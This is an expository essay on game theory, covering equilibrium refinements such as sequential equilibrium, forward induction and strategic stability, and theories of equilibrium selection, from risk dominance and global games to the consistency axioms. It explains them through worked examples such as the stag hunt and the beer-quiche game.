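David Kreps and Robert Wilson took a different approach in 1982 by defining sequential equilibrium, which consists of strategies together with beliefs. The beliefs state how likely a player thinks each possible history is whenever that player has to move. Each player's plan must be optimal from every such point onward, given those beliefs and the other players' strategies. The beliefs must also be consistent, meaning they are the limit of the beliefs Bayes' rule would give if every action had a small positive probability.

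If both products are sound, no belief makes fighting worthwhile, so sequential equilibrium rules out the threat. If one is defective, the incumbent can still credibly threaten to fight, provided it believes that an entrant has the defective product with probability at least 2/3. Consistency allows this belief because the firm stays out in this equilibrium, and the definition doesn't restrict which product an unexpected entrant is more likely to have. For almost all payoffs, sequential and perfect equilibria coincide. The main advantage of Kreps and Wilson's definition is that it makes the beliefs explicit, so people can argue about whether they are plausible.

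Sequential equilibrium also depends on how the analyst draws the game. Suppose the firm decides whether to enter and only afterwards which product to launch. It has the same options as before, but entry now starts a subgame in which the sound product is better for the firm whatever the incumbent does, so the incumbent accommodates and the firm enters. Hillas and Kohlberg regard this as a defect, because splitting one choice into two does not change anyone's incentives. Selten thought that the order of decisions contains information that the table leaves out.

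### Trusting someone who has just surprised you

All these definitions assume that a player who has just made an irrational move will act rationally from then on. Selten's version treats each mistake as independent of the others. A game that van Damme adapts from Philip Reny shows why this is hard to accept. Two players take turns choosing whether to take a pot of money, and whoever takes it leaves the other with nothing. Player 1 can take $1 or let the pot grow to $2. Player 2 can then take the $2 or leave it. If player 2 leaves it, player 1 chooses between taking $4 and a split that gives both players $3.

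By backward induction, player 1 would take the 4 at the end, so player 2 would take the 2, so player 1 takes the dollar at once. But player 2 gets to move only if player 1 has left the dollar, which by this argument a rational player 1 would not do. If player 2 concludes that player 1 is unusual and will share at the end with probability above 2/3, player 2 does better to leave the 2. And if player 1 thinks there is more than a 1/4 chance that player 2 will reason this way, leaving the dollar is rational.

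Selten had described a similar puzzle, the chain-store paradox, in 1978. A chain store faces a different potential entrant in each of a fixed number of towns in turn, and every entrant knows what happened before. By backward induction, the chain should accommodate every entrant. Most people expect it to fight early entrants to scare off later ones, and Selten observed that even people who accept the backward-induction argument don't act on it. He concluded that a theory of perfect rationality may have limited relevance to how people behave. Others blamed the model, because if there is a tiny probability that the chain enjoys price wars, even a chain that doesn't enjoy them will fight while many towns remain, and entrants will stay away.

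Critics such as Ken Binmore and Philip Reny argue that backward induction relies on an assumption, common knowledge of rationality, that a player's move can refute. Robert Aumann replied in 1995 with a proof that this assumption does imply backward induction in games where players move one at a time and see all earlier moves. The proof doesn't fully answer the critics, because they ask what a player should think after seeing a move that shows the assumption was false.

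Hillas and Kohlberg defend backward induction as a way to test whether a rational player would leave the dollar. We suppose that a rational player did leave it and work out what would follow. If the analysis confirms that leaving it was a mistake, the test is complete, and we needn't also predict what player 2 would do after an event that rational players never cause. This argument supports the prediction that player 1 takes the dollar, but not the complete plan that backward induction assigns to player 2.

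How much we can rule out also depends on how players interpret unexpected moves. Drew Fudenberg, Kreps and David Levine showed in 1988 that every Nash equilibrium is self-enforcing, including those with empty threats, if an unexpected move can mean that anyone's payoffs may differ from the game's description. Refinements therefore assume that players doubt their predictions about each other before they doubt the description of the game.

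### Reading a surprise as a plan

Sometimes a surprising move has a perfectly rational explanation. Suppose player 1 can take 2 for certain, leaving player 2 with 0, or give up the 2 and play a game known as the battle of the sexes, in which both players want to choose the same thing but disagree about which:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

In one equilibrium, player 1 takes the 2 because both players expect B if the second game is played. This equilibrium is subgame-perfect, since both choosing B is an equilibrium of the second game. It is even proper, because if player 2 is going to choose B, player 1 earns nothing by entering and choosing A but 1 by entering and choosing B. Entering and choosing B is therefore the smaller and more likely mistake, so player 2 should expect B.

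But a rational player 1 would not give up a certain 2 to play B, which can earn at most 1. Entering makes sense only if player 1 is aiming for 3. Player 2 should therefore infer that player 1 will choose A, and should choose A too. Player 1 foresees this and enters. This reasoning is called forward induction. Like backward induction, it assumes that players will be rational in the future, but it also assumes, wherever possible, that they were rational in the past.

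Forward induction can have strange consequences. Suppose player 1 no longer has the option of a certain 2, but can publicly burn 1 unit of payoff before the battle of the sexes. Burning and then playing B earns at most 0, while player 1 can guarantee 3/4 by not burning and playing A a quarter of the time. So burning signals A, player 2 plays A too, and player 1 gets 3 − 1 = 2. But not burning and then playing B earns at most 1, which is less than the 2 from burning. Not burning therefore signals A as well, and player 1 gets the full 3. Van Damme's summary is that the ability to hurt oneself confers power. Player 1's intention to play A is a lot to infer from a decision not to burn payoff, and Harsanyi and Selten's theory of equilibrium selection rejects forward induction.

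In-Koo Cho and Kreps applied a related idea to signalling games in 1987. Their intuitive criterion limits what the receiver may believe after an unexpected signal. The receiver should rule out any type of sender that could not gain by sending the signal, however the receiver responded. The equilibrium fails the criterion if another type would then surely gain by sending it.

*Sufficient conditions for stable equilibria* (Govindan and Wilson, 2006) illustrates the criterion with a game usually told as a story about breakfast. A stranger, who is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, orders either beer or quiche. A bully sees the order and decides whether to fight. The stranger gets 1 for ordering the breakfast he prefers (beer if he is strong, quiche if he is weak), plus 2 if the bully doesn't fight him. The bully gets 1 for fighting a weak stranger or not fighting a strong one, and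 0 otherwise.

In one sequential equilibrium, everyone orders quiche. The bully spares quiche eaters because most of them are strong, but would fight a beer drinker, believing that only the weak order beer. This belief is consistent because nobody orders beer in this equilibrium. But a weak stranger already gets 3, the highest possible payoff, so switching to beer could not help. A strong stranger gets 2 and would get 3 with beer if the bully stayed away. Under the intuitive criterion, the bully must therefore conclude that a beer drinker is strong and stay away. Strong strangers would then switch to beer, so the criterion rules out this equilibrium. Another equilibrium, in which everyone orders beer, satisfies the criterion.

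The criterion does not rule out the equilibrium in the previous section's hiring game, where all workers took a useless course because the employer distrusted anyone who skipped it. Able workers get 3 − 1 = 2 in that equilibrium and the others get 3 − 2 = 1. Either type would get 3 by skipping the course and being hired anyway, so the employer can't rule out either type. Jeffrey Banks and Joel Sobel proposed a stronger test in 1987, which gives more weight to types that would gain under a wider range of responses. This test supports the employer's suspicion, because a less able worker gains by skipping the course if the chance of being hired is above 1/3, and an able one only if it is above 2/3.

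### Strategic stability

By the mid-1980s, game theorists had several tests for ruling out equilibria, each with its own failures. In 1986, Elon Kohlberg and Mertens tried to replace them with one definition. They wanted a solution that exists for every game and never uses a weakly dominated strategy, one that another strategy always matches and sometimes beats. The solution should satisfy both backward and forward induction and survive the removal of strategies that no rational player would use. It should also be invariant, meaning it does not change if we list a mixture of existing strategies as an additional option.

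No single equilibrium can satisfy all of this. Suppose player 1 can take 2 for certain or play matching pennies for a prize of 1, which player 1 wins if the coins match. Player 1 should take the 2, but player 2 still needs a plan in case player 1 plays. Heads and tails are both irrational for player 1, so we may delete either. If we delete heads, player 2 should show heads, because only tails remains for player 1; if we delete tails, player 2 should show tails. Under backward induction, player 2 should show each half the time. We can avoid this conflict by accepting a set of equilibria as the solution. Player 1 takes the 2 in every equilibrium in the set, but player 2's plan can differ.

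Kohlberg and Mertens called a closed set of equilibria stable if, for *every* pattern of sufficiently small mistakes, the game with those mistakes has an equilibrium near the set, and if no smaller closed set has this property. Perfect equilibrium requires a nearby equilibrium for only one pattern of mistakes. Their definition did not have all the properties they wanted, because in an example by Faruk Gul a stable set does not contain the game's only subgame-perfect equilibrium. A few years later, Mertens used algebraic topology to construct a definition that has all of these properties, but Govindan and Wilson note that it is hard for non-specialists to use.

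The requirements are more closely connected than they look. In the choice between a certain 2 and the battle of the sexes, we can give player 1 the further option of taking the 2 with probability 3/4 and otherwise playing A. Player 1 could already do this with a random device. We can then draw the game so that player 1 first decides whether to take the 2 outright, and otherwise chooses between A, B and the mixture while player 2 chooses between A and B. In this subgame, player 1 earns 2.25 from the mixture if player 2 chooses A and 1.5 if player 2 chooses B, compared with 0 and 1 from playing B. So player 1 never plays B in the subgame, player 2 chooses A, and ordinary backward induction gives the forward-induction result.

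Govindan and Wilson proved a general theorem of this kind about theories that satisfy invariance and a strong form of backward induction. The second condition requires that, for every pattern of small mistakes, the chosen set contain a quasi-perfect equilibrium selected by that pattern. The sets chosen by such a theory are stable in Kohlberg and Mertens's sense, except that they need not be as small as possible. This makes stability harder to dismiss as a technical device, though someone who rejects invariance, as Selten did, can still reject the conclusion.

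Even stability doesn't guarantee forward induction. Van Damme had proposed that if only one equilibrium of the later game gives player 1 more than the certain payoff from staying out, entering should signal that equilibrium. Hauk and Hurkens (1999), in *On Forward Induction and Evolutionary and Strategic Stability*, found that none of the known stability concepts always selects it. They also found games where van Damme's principle is too demanding. In one, player 1 can take 37.5 or enter, and the only later equilibrium worth more than that pays about 37.7. That equilibrium is in mixed strategies and leaves player 2 indifferent between all three actions, two of which would give player 1 an average of 25 or less. Player 1 therefore has good reason to stay out even if player 2 reads the signal correctly. One concept did always agree with forward induction in this class of games. It came from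 evolutionary game theory, which replaces reasoning players with populations whose strategies spread or die out.

### Why patient players keep their many equilibria

Most of these refinements rule out few of the folk theorem's equilibria, because they remove threats that players would not want to carry out. The threats in the repeated prisoner's dilemma are already credible, and they remain so when players make occasional mistakes. With δ = 0.9 and an opponent who permanently retaliates against defection, cooperating earns a total of 30 and defecting earns 14. If each player chooses the wrong action by mistake in one round out of a hundred, the totals are still about 27 and 14. Beliefs about hidden events don't matter either, because everyone has seen every past action.

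Forward induction is a possible exception. Suppose two players play the battle of the sexes twice and plan to choose A both times, which would give player 1 a total of 6 and player 2 a total of 2. If player 2 chooses B in the first round, both get 0. Player 2 can now beat the planned total of 2 only by getting 3 in the second round, so player 1 should infer that player 2 will choose B again, and choose B as well. The deviation raises player 2's total from 2 to 3, so the original plan is not stable. Van Damme suggests that only a few outcomes of a repeated game may be stable, but adds that general results are lacking.

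### Renegotiation and Markov strategies

Researchers often reduce the number of equilibria in long games by adding restrictions that go beyond individual rationality. One addresses players' temptation to renegotiate whenever a punishment hurts them both. In 1989, Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin, and independently Douglas Bernheim and Debraj Ray, proposed that an equilibrium should be renegotiation-proof. In the weak version, play after one history can't be worse for every player than play after another history of the same equilibrium.

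This excludes permanent retaliation, since after a defection both players expect 10 when they could return to 30. It also excludes the joint punishment in Work and Sabotage, where both players expect 3.5 at the start of the punishment and could have 5 by skipping it. But it doesn't exclude cooperation. Suppose a player who defects must make amends by cooperating for one round while the other defects, after which both cooperate again. With δ = 0.9, the offender then expects 0 + 27 = 27 and the victim 5 + 27 = 32. Forgiving at once would give the victim only 30, so the two can't agree to skip the punishment. The original defection earns 5 + 0.9 × 27 = 29.3, which is less than the 30 from continued cooperation.

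Mutual defection forever also passes the weak test, because all its continuations are equally bad. Stronger versions also compare an equilibrium with other equilibria, but under them some games have no solution. The approach assumes that players who have just seen one agreement broken can make another and believe in it. If a defection destroys trust, the players may be stuck with the punishment even though both would like to escape it.

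The other common restriction is Markov perfection, which Maskin and Jean Tirole developed. It keeps the subgame-perfect equilibria in which strategies depend on the past only through things that still affect payoffs. For example, two fishing fleets may respond to the current stock of fish, but not to who depleted it. This makes complicated games far easier to solve, and a player whose opponents all follow such strategies loses nothing by doing the same. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, however, the past never affects later payoffs, so the only Markov equilibrium is constant defection. The repeated stag hunt still has at least two Markov equilibria, Stag forever and Hare forever.

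Markov perfection excludes all rewards and punishments that depend only on past conduct, though many researchers study repeated games to understand them. Rationality doesn't require this restriction, since a player who ignores history is making a mistake against an opponent who retaliates. The restriction is also sensitive to trivial changes in payoffs. Suppose that once anyone has defected, both players lose 0.01 in every later round, whatever they do. Payoffs now depend on whether anyone has defected, so permanent retaliation counts as a Markov strategy and can sustain cooperation again.

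## How can a theory choose among the equilibria that remain?

The stag hunt has two pure-strategy equilibria that no refinement can separate: Stag, which pays each player 6, and Hare, which pays each 3. If the players choose differently, the one who plays Stag gets 0 and the one who plays Hare gets 5. Both equilibria are strict, so a player who deviates alone does worse. As van Damme notes, strict equilibria satisfy every test of self-enforcement that game theorists had proposed. Predicting a single outcome therefore requires a selection criterion.

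### The better equilibrium and the safer one

Payoff dominance selects the equilibrium that gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. In the stag hunt, it selects Stag, which gives each player 6 instead of 3. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who named the criterion in a 1988 book, argued that players should have no trouble expecting the equilibrium they all prefer.

But playing Stag requires trust, and talking beforehand may not create it. Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that in games like this one, even a player who intends to play Hare wants the other to play Stag, because that raises the Hare player's payoff from 3 to 5. Honest and dishonest players would therefore both promise Stag, so the listener learns nothing from the promise. In Mailath's team game, by contrast, a worker who slacks gets 3 whatever the others do and has no reason to mislead them.

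Risk dominance compares what players lose by deviating alone from each equilibrium. A player loses 6 − 5 = 1 by leaving Stag and 3 − 0 = 3 by leaving Hare. The product of the two players' losses is 1 for Stag and 9 for Hare, so Hare, with the larger product, is risk-dominant. We can also express risk dominance in terms of beliefs. If the other player chooses Stag with probability p, Stag earns 6p and Hare earns 5p + 3(1 − p), so Stag is better only if p is above 0.75. A player who thinks both actions are equally likely expects 3 from Stag and 4 from Hare.

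Harsanyi and Selten showed that the product rule follows from four conditions on how to select an equilibrium in games with two players, two actions each and two strict equilibria. The selection rule must always choose one equilibrium or declare a tie. It must declare a tie in symmetric games where the players prefer different equilibria. Making an equilibrium more attractive to a player can't count against it. The choice may depend only on the players' best replies.

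This last condition is the controversial one, because it excludes payoff dominance. Suppose we take 5 from each player whenever the *other* player chooses Stag. Neither player can avoid this loss by changing their own action, so the best replies and the 0.75 threshold stay the same. But joint Stag now pays each player 1 and joint Hare pays 3, so payoff dominance now selects Hare. The two games should have the same solution if only individual incentives matter, but their solutions may differ if it matters that both players prefer the same equilibrium.

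### Harsanyi and Selten's general theory

Harsanyi and Selten wanted a procedure that selects exactly one equilibrium in any finite game. They also required the solution to depend only on the game's mathematical structure.

The procedure first adds mistakes to the game, so that every player takes every action with at least a small probability ε. The analyst solves this game and then lets ε shrink to zero. To solve it, the analyst first replaces any part that can be solved on its own, such as a subgame, with its solution. The analyst then removes inferior actions and merges equivalent ones. An action is inferior if some other action is a best reply to all the same beliefs and to others as well.

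If several equilibria remain, the analyst looks for the smallest sets of actions that contain every best reply to beliefs about actions in the same set. In the stag hunt, Stag for both players is one such set and Hare for both is another. Each set supplies one candidate. The analyst compares the candidates in pairs, using payoff dominance where it gives an answer and risk dominance otherwise, and keeps the least dominated ones. If more than one remains, the analyst derives a new candidate from their average. In the stag hunt, payoff dominance selects Stag because both players do better when both choose it.

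Risk dominance has no simple product formula in larger games. Harsanyi and Selten defined it for these games by imagining how expectations would develop among players who know that one of two equilibria is the solution but not which. In the stag hunt, each player supposes that the other knows which equilibrium is the solution, and assigns probability z to it being Stag. A player with z above 0.75 would choose Stag. The other player doesn't know z and treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so each initially expects the other to choose Stag with probability 0.25.

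The tracing procedure turns these initial expectations into an equilibrium. Each player gives weight t to what the other actually plans and 1 − t to the initial expectation, and t rises gradually from 0 to 1. At t = 0, Hare has an expected payoff of 3.5 and Stag 1.5, so both players plan Hare. As t rises, each player gives more weight to the other's plan to play Hare, which increases Hare's advantage over Stag. The procedure therefore selects the equilibrium in which both play Hare, as the product rule does.

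The procedure can also resolve conflicting plans. Suppose player 1 initially expects Stag from player 2 with probability 0.9, while player 2 expects it from player 1 with probability 0.5. Player 1 then plans Stag and player 2 plans Hare. As t rises, player 1 would switch to Hare at t = 1/6, and player 2 would switch to Stag at t = 1/2. Player 1 switches first, after which both plan Hare and neither wants to change. If both would switch at the same t, this version of the procedure gives no clear answer, but Harsanyi and Selten used a more complicated version that does.

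The theory makes precise predictions about bargaining. If two people must name the same division of a dollar or get nothing, it selects an equal split, because that division has the largest product of payoffs. If one of them has a fallback worth α, that person gets the larger of 1/2 and √α. A fallback of 0.20 therefore leaves the share at 0.50, while one of 0.36 raises it to 0.60. Some predictions are harder to interpret. Werner Güth and Selten applied the theory to the sale of an artwork that might be a forgery and found that the price jumps at certain parameter values, but they admitted that they had no plausible intuition for the jumps.

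The theory also has an odd solution for the battle of the sexes, where both players want to match but player 1 prefers A and player 2 prefers B. The players' positions mirror each other, so a theory based only on structure provides no grounds for favouring A or B. Its solution is the mixed equilibrium, in which each player chooses their own favourite with probability 3/4. The players then fail to match five times out of eight and receive an average payoff of 3/4 each, less than either would get by always giving in to the other. Because the solution depends only on the game's structure, the theory also rules out forward induction. If player 1 gives up a certain payoff of 2 to play this game, the game and its solution stay the same, so player 2 must regard the decision as a mistake.

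### The case for and against payoff dominance

Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority because they assumed that rational players can rely on each other to act in their common interest. In a postscript to their book, they accepted Aumann's point that communication alone might not get players to the better equilibrium. They wrote that anyone who regards payoff dominance as part of rationality has to build it into the definition of rationality. Van Damme finds their arguments for doing so unconvincing.

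Harsanyi later gave up the priority of payoff dominance. *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (Harsanyi, 1995) measures how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, calculates a theoretical probability for every equilibrium from these measurements, and selects the most probable one. The new theory doesn't rank equilibria by their payoffs, and it selects Hare in the stag hunt. Comparing all equilibria at once also avoids the cycles that the earlier pairwise comparisons can produce in larger games, where one equilibrium can risk-dominate a second, the second a third, and the third the first.

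### A little doubt about the payoffs

The case for risk dominance would be stronger if risk dominance could be derived from assumptions that aren't about risk. Carlsson and van Damme (1993) did this in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* by assuming that each player observes the payoffs with a small private error. Suppose the payoff from Hare is x against Hare and x + 2 against Stag, while the payoff from Stag remains 6 against Stag and 0 against Hare. In the usual stag hunt, x is 3. Whatever the other player does, Stag is better if x is below 0 and Hare is better if x is above 4. If x is between 0 and 4, there is one equilibrium in which both players choose Stag and another in which both choose Hare.

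Suppose x is drawn uniformly from −1 to 5, and each player sees it with an error of at most 0.1. A player who thinks the other will play Stag with probability q expects 6q from Stag and the observed value plus 2q from Hare. Hare is better if the observed value is above 4q, so a player who sees more than 4 plays Hare whatever q is.

For a player who sees slightly less than 4, there is almost an even chance that the other has seen more than 4 and will play Hare, so q can't be much above 1/2, and Hare is again better. This first round of reasoning lowers the boundary for playing Hare from 4 to about 3.85. The same argument then applies to a player who sees slightly less than 3.85, and so on down to 2, where even odds make the two actions equally good. A similar argument starts at 0, below which Stag is better whatever the other player does, and works upward to 2. Players therefore choose Stag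 if they see less than 2 and Hare if they see more.

A player who deviates alone loses 4 − x from joint Stag and x from joint Hare, so 2 is also the point at which risk dominance switches from Stag to Hare as x rises. In the usual game, with x = 3, both players choose Hare, even though each is certain that x is close to 3 and that joint Stag would be better for both. A player who sees 3 can't rule out that the other saw 3.2, and a player who saw 3.2 couldn't rule out that the other saw 3.4. The same reasoning continues up to values of x at which Hare is better whatever the other player does.

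The reasoning still holds when the error is made smaller, and van Damme and Carlsson found the same result for other distributions of x and of the errors. But if there is no error at all, both equilibria return. The argument also needs some possible games in which one action is better whatever the other player does, even if the actual game is far from them. If everyone knew from the start that x was between 1 and 3, there would be no such games and the reasoning could not start.

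Shin, Rob and Morris (1995), in *p-Dominance and Belief Potential*, extended this logic to games with more actions. An equilibrium is p-dominant if each player's equilibrium action is a best reply whenever that player assigns probability at least p to the others playing their equilibrium actions. In the usual stag hunt, Hare is 0.25-dominant and Stag is only 0.75-dominant. The belief potential measures how easily doubts can spread through the players' private information. If an equilibrium is p-dominant for some p below the belief potential, it is the only one that survives.

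### Rare mistakes in a population

A population can also settle on the risk-dominant equilibrium when its members don't reason about each other. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) models a finite population whose members move towards whichever action has been doing better, but occasionally switch by mistake. These mistakes can move the population between equilibria, when it would otherwise stay forever at the first one it reached. The long-run outcome depends on how many mistakes each move requires. H. Peyton Young published a related model in the same year.

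Suppose 100 people meet in random pairs to play the stag hunt. Stag does better only if more than about 75 of them play it. If everyone plays Stag, about 25 simultaneous mistakes are enough to make Hare the better action, and everyone else then switches to it. Moving the population from Hare to Stag takes about 75 simultaneous mistakes. If each person makes a mistake with probability 0.01 per period, the population is roughly 10¹⁰⁰ times less likely to leave Hare than to leave Stag. In the long run, it therefore spends almost all its time at Hare.

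Mailath and colleagues proved that, in large populations, rare mistakes lead to the risk-dominant equilibrium in every symmetric game of this kind. If every action has the same worst possible payoff, that equilibrium is also payoff-dominant. The proof assumes that mistakes are equally likely whichever equilibrium the population is in, and other kinds of noise can lead to a different equilibrium.

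But a population can take too long to reach the long-run equilibrium for that prediction to be useful. In this example, a population that starts at Stag would stay there for more than 10²⁶ periods on average, so a forecast for any realistic period should rely on the starting point. Glenn Ellison showed in 1993 that change can be much faster if players interact only with their neighbours. Suppose the 100 players stand in a circle and each plays against the two beside them. If two adjacent players switch to Hare by mistake, each has one neighbour playing Hare, which is enough to make Hare the better action. The players on either side switch for the same reason, and Hare spreads around the circle in about 50 periods. With the same error rate, some adjacent pair makes this mistake together about once every 100 periods. Stag can't spread this way, because a player needs both neighbours to play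 Stag before choosing it.

### Larger hunting parties

Tracing, uncertain payoffs and rare mistakes all lead to the same equilibrium when two players have two actions each. With more players, they can disagree. In a simple version of the hunt, n players each get 1 if all of them choose Stag. A player who chooses Stag gets 0 if anyone else doesn't, and a player who chooses Hare gets x regardless. From results that van Damme and Mailath report, we can work out the highest x at which each method still selects Stag:

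| | 2 players | 3 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tracing procedure** | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| **Slightly uncertain payoffs** | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| **Rare mistakes** | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

In the tracing procedure, each player initially expects any other to choose Stag with probability 1 − x, so the procedure selects Stag if (1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹ is above x. With uncertain payoffs, Stag is selected if x is below 1/n. In a population whose members make rare mistakes, Stag is selected if it does better than Hare when half the population plays it, which requires x to be below (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹. Under all three methods, Stag is harder to sustain in larger groups, because small doubts about each person add up to a large doubt about the whole group. But with three players and x = 0.3, the first two methods select Stag and the third selects Hare.

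### What the payoff table leaves out

In 1960, Thomas Schelling proposed that people often coordinate on whatever seems obvious, which he called a focal point. Sometimes the payoffs make an outcome obvious, as when two people split a sum equally. What seems obvious can also depend on the setting or on past experience. As Mailath points out, everyone stopping at green lights and going at red would also be an equilibrium. Drivers never consider it because they have learned the opposite rule.

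A payoff table can't represent this kind of knowledge. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each gets 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. Swapping the words "left" and "right" leaves the table unchanged. A rule that uses only the payoffs must therefore treat the two sides alike, and in the only equilibrium that does so, each driver picks a side at random and they collide half the time. If two people want to meet and have ten equally good places to choose from, the same approach brings them together one time in ten. People who know the local custom or a well-known landmark can succeed much more often.

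Harsanyi and Selten ruled out this information by insisting that only the mathematical structure counts. An analyst could add names and history to the description of the game, but would still need to know which details the players will notice and expect each other to notice. Focal points also don't determine which equilibrium players will choose in the stag hunt, since Stag may stand out because it is best for everyone, and Hare because it is safe.

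### Selection in long games

In long games, payoff dominance often selects no equilibrium because none is best for every player. When a single stag hunt follows one round of the prisoner's dilemma, one equilibrium pays 9 to each player, but another pays 6 to one and 11 to the other. The infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma has the same problem, since patient players can sustain equilibria in which one of them averages more than the 3 per round they would each get from mutual cooperation.

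Risk dominance can still compare two particular strategies. Suppose each player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma will either retaliate permanently after the first defection or defect constantly. With a discount factor of δ = 0.75, their total payoffs are:

| | Permanent retaliation | Constant defection |
|---|---|---|
| **Permanent retaliation** | 12, 12 | 3, 8 |
| **Constant defection** | 8, 3 | 4, 4 |

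This is another stag hunt, but now the cooperative equilibrium is also the safer one. A player who deviates from it alone loses 12 − 8 = 4, while one who deviates alone from constant defection loses only 4 − 3 = 1. If a player believes with probability p that the other will use permanent retaliation, cooperating is better when 4p > 1 − p, which requires only p > 0.2.

For any δ, leaving the cooperative equilibrium costs

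3/(1 − δ) − 5 − δ/(1 − δ) = (4δ − 2)/(1 − δ),

and leaving constant defection always costs 1. Cooperation is an equilibrium when the first cost is at least 0, which gives the threshold of 0.5 found earlier. It is risk-dominant when the first cost is greater than 1, which requires δ above 0.6. The belief needed to make cooperation worthwhile is p = (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1). It falls from certainty at δ = 0.5 to one half at 0.6 and about 0.06 at 0.9. Between 0.5 and 0.6, cooperation is an equilibrium, but players need to be more than half sure of each other to choose it.

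The payoff from being exploited affects the risk-dominance threshold but not the equilibrium threshold. Lowering it makes trying to cooperate riskier, but neither player receives it while both follow the plan. If it falls from 0 to −1, the risk-dominance threshold rises to about 0.67 and the equilibrium threshold stays at 0.5. These figures come from comparing only two of the infinitely many strategies, so they don't show which equilibrium of the whole game is safest.

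A criterion can also select different outcomes depending on whether we apply it to the whole game or to each subgame. In an example of van Damme's, player 3 can end the game with 1 for everyone or let players 1 and 2 play on. If they both choose A, all three players get 2. If they both choose B, they get 3 each and player 3 gets nothing. If their choices differ, nobody gets anything. Among the equilibria of the whole game, everyone prefers the one in which player 3 lets the others play on and they choose A. But once they are playing on, players 1 and 2 both prefer B. If player 3 expects payoff dominance to govern that subgame, player 3 does better to end the game and take 1.

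Harsanyi and Selten's theory requires the solution of a subgame to depend only on what remains to be played. This rules out cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma followed by a stag hunt, because the stag hunt is the same game whatever happened before it. The theory must select the same equilibrium there whether or not the players cooperated, so cooperating in the first stage earns no reward in the second. Applying payoff dominance to the second stage leaves them with 7 each instead of 9.

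The same requirement rules out cooperation in the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. Only constant defection remains, as with Markov perfection, even at δ = 0.75, where permanent retaliation is risk-dominant in the comparison above. To predict cooperation between patient players, a theory has to let their choice of equilibrium depend on their past actions.

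## Why is there no general theory of equilibrium selection?

Harsanyi's first theory selected Stag in the stag hunt, and his second selected Hare. Game theorists have not settled on either theory or any other, partly for mathematical reasons. Some requirements that seem harmless rule out selecting among equilibria entirely. Also, changes to a game too small for any observer to detect can make almost any equilibrium the only reasonable one.

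### Answers that fit together across games

A theory of selection has to solve many games, so we can ask whether its solutions are consistent with each other. Suppose it solves a game with several players, and some of them commit to the strategies it gives them. The others then face a smaller game, called the reduced game, in which the committed players' strategies are fixed. Consistency requires that the strategies the theory gave the remaining players also solve the reduced game. *An Axiomatization of Nash Equilibria in Economic Situations* (Peleg and Sudhölter, 1997) explains the idea with players who announce their strategies and leave, after which those who stay should have no need to revise theirs.

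*Equilibrium Selection and Consistency* (Norde, Potters and colleagues, 1996) combines consistency with two other requirements. The theory must give every game at least one solution, and in a one-player game, the player must maximise their payoff. Only one theory satisfies all three requirements, and it counts every Nash equilibrium of every game as a solution. A theory that discards even one equilibrium therefore violates at least one requirement.

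The proof first shows that every solution is a Nash equilibrium. If we fix all players but one at the solution, the remaining player is alone in the reduced game and must maximise, so each player's strategy is a best reply to the others. The second step is to show that any equilibrium of a game is also a solution. We add players to build a larger game with only one equilibrium, in which the original players keep their strategies from the equilibrium we started with. Fixing the new players at that equilibrium gives back the original game. The theory must solve the larger game, and by the first step the solution can only be its one equilibrium. By consistency, the equilibrium we started with then solves the original game.

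We can see this by adding a third player to the stag hunt, an official who chooses at the same time as the two hunters. The official can do nothing, for a payoff of 0, or intervene by adding 4 to the payoff of anyone who chooses Stag. Intervening gives the official a payoff of 4 if the first hunter chooses Hare and −1 if that hunter chooses Stag, so the official intervenes if the first hunter chooses Stag with probability below 0.8. But the bonus makes Stag better whatever the other hunter does, so the first hunter would then choose Stag for certain, which contradicts a probability below 0.8. In equilibrium the probability must therefore be at least 0.8. This is above the 0.75 that makes Stag worthwhile without a bonus, so the second hunter chooses Stag, and so does the first. In the only equilibrium, both hunters choose Stag and the official does nothing. If we fix the official's choice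 at doing nothing, the ordinary stag hunt remains, so joint Stag must be one of its solutions.

Now suppose the bonus goes to Hare, and the official earns 4 from intervening if the first hunter chooses Stag and loses 1 otherwise. By the same reasoning, joint Hare is the only equilibrium, so it must be a solution of the stag hunt too. Peleg and Sudhölter's general construction gives every player a twin who wants to copy them, with payoffs arranged so that only the chosen equilibrium remains.

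An earlier theorem by Peleg and Stef Tijs, which van Damme reports, was easier to resist. It assumed that any combination of strategies that solves every reduced game also solves the whole game. This assumption admits all the equilibria almost by definition, so someone who wants to select among them can reject it. Norde and colleagues replaced it with the requirement that a solution exist.

### Which requirement could a theory drop?

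We could give up existence and accept only strict equilibria, which remain strict when some players commit. But matching pennies would then have no solution, and the stag hunt would still have two. *On the inconsistency of equilibrium refinement* (2003) considers a similar idea and identifies a class of games in which it remains consistent. Giving up maximisation is worse, because a person choosing alone could then follow the theory and take less when more is available.

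That leaves consistency, and there is a decent argument for dropping it. When the official can reward Hare, the hunters choose Hare because the official would intervene if they were likely to choose Stag. Once the official has committed to doing nothing, that reason is gone, and a supporter of payoff dominance can reasonably recommend Stag. But economists often study one market while holding behaviour elsewhere at its predicted level, and without consistency, the theory may give a different solution for that market alone than for the same market within the whole economy. Refinements have the same problem. For example, trembling-hand perfect equilibria always exist and maximise in one-player games, so the theorem implies that they violate consistency.

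Because the proof adds players, it doesn't apply to a theory that covers only two-player games. Brandl and Brandt's *An Axiomatic Characterization of Nash Equilibrium* later removed this limitation with three requirements for a fixed number of players. If one of a player's actions is better than all their others whatever anyone else does, the player must give it some probability. Duplicating an action must make no real difference. And if a strategy combination solves two games, it must also solve the game in which a coin toss picks one of the two after the players have chosen their actions. Again, only the set of all Nash equilibria satisfies the requirements.

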